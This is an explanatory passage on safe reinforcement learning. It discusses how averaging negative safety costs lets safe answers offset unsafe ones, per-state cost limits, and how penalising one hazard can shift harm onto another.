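Averaging causes a further problem for language models, because cost scores can be negative and safe answers can therefore offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a model's answers to two requests have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, the starting model's average cost was already below the limit, but nearly half of its answers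 were unsafe. Further training on the average cost did not make it safer.

To fix this, they replace each cost c with max{c, 0} before averaging. The two answers then count as 0 and 5, so the very safe one can no longer offset the unsafe one. With this change, the number of unsafe answers fell during training. But Peng and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to find a model that is safe on every request. Pandit and colleagues keep their limit on the average because they expect a limit on every answer to make training brittle, with the worst answer dominating.

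In robotics, a designer can set a limit for every state. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) train a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state. Their constraint is a minimum reward, but the method also works for costs. Suppose the expected remaining cost must stay at or below 2 in every state. The steady route meets this limit throughout. The risky route meets it at the start, where the expected cost is 1, but breaks it once an accident has begun and the remaining cost is 100.

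A limit of this kind ignores how likely a state is, so a one-in-a-million accident would rule out the route as firmly as a likely accident would. The limit may also be impossible to meet in some states. Bohez and colleagues give the example of a pendulum task that requires a minimum reward for being upright, even while the pendulum is still swinging up. Ganai and colleagues therefore use two objectives. Where the agent can avoid violations, it maximises reward while avoiding them. Elsewhere, it minimises total future violations. They chose the total because an earlier method minimised only the worst violation, which left the agent free to commit any number of smaller ones.

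A limit of zero cost in every state does not require a separate constraint for each state. If costs are never negative, an expected total cost of zero already means that the probability of incurring any cost is zero, and a large enough penalty achieves this wherever a harmless policy exists. Separate multipliers are useful mainly when the designer allows some cost but wants to control where the agent incurs it.

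### One hazard in exchange for another

Suppose a robot can reach a neighbouring building by a footpath or a service road. C₁ counts the metres it travels among pedestrians, weighted by λ₁, and C₂ counts the metres it travels among cyclists, weighted by λ₂. The designer fixes λ₂ at 0.5.

| Route | R | C₁ | C₂ | Score at λ₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 − 3λ₁ |
| Road | 8 | 0 | 3 | 6.5 |

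The routes tie at λ₁ = 7/6. When λ₁ rises past this value, the first cost falls from 3 to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 3. If a metre among cyclists is more dangerous than a metre among pedestrians, the heavier penalty increases the total harm.

Raising one cost's weight while the other weights stay fixed still can't raise that cost. The proof for C₁ is the earlier one with R − λ₂C₂ as the return. This combined return can't rise either, and here it falls from 10 to 6.5. But the proof doesn't limit C₂ alone. If the designer multiplies both weights by the same factor, the total λ₁C₁ + λ₂C₂, computed with the original weights, can't rise, though one of the two costs may.

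For a language model with a divergence penalty, the effect on the second cost has an exact formula. The earlier derivation gives

$$\frac{dC_2}{d\lambda_1} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c_1, c_2)}{\beta}$$

for each request. Raising the first weight lowers the second kind of harm if the two tend to occur in the same answers, and raises it if answers that avoid one tend to contain the other. A developer can estimate this covariance from sampled answers before changing the weight.

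The defender's best reply is to give every known hazard its own budget and its own adjusted multiplier. *CSPO* states the constrained problem in this form. With budgets of 2 for pedestrians and 1 for cyclists, the robot can meet both by taking the footpath on two trips in three. With budgets of 1 and 1, no mixture of these routes meets both, because the two costs always add up to 3. The robot then needs a safer route or permission to stay parked. When limits conflict, Ganai and colleagues' method can give strict constraints priority over softer ones.

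Current benchmarks may not show whether trained agents exchange hazards like this. In the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used, the cost adds up several kinds of violation, so a robot that hit fewer vases but crossed more danger areas could have the same total. They say they did not test several constraints at once. A designer can check for such exchanges by recording each hazard separately, including those with no weight in training. The unmeasured harm in the covered passage is one of these, a second cost with a weight of zero.
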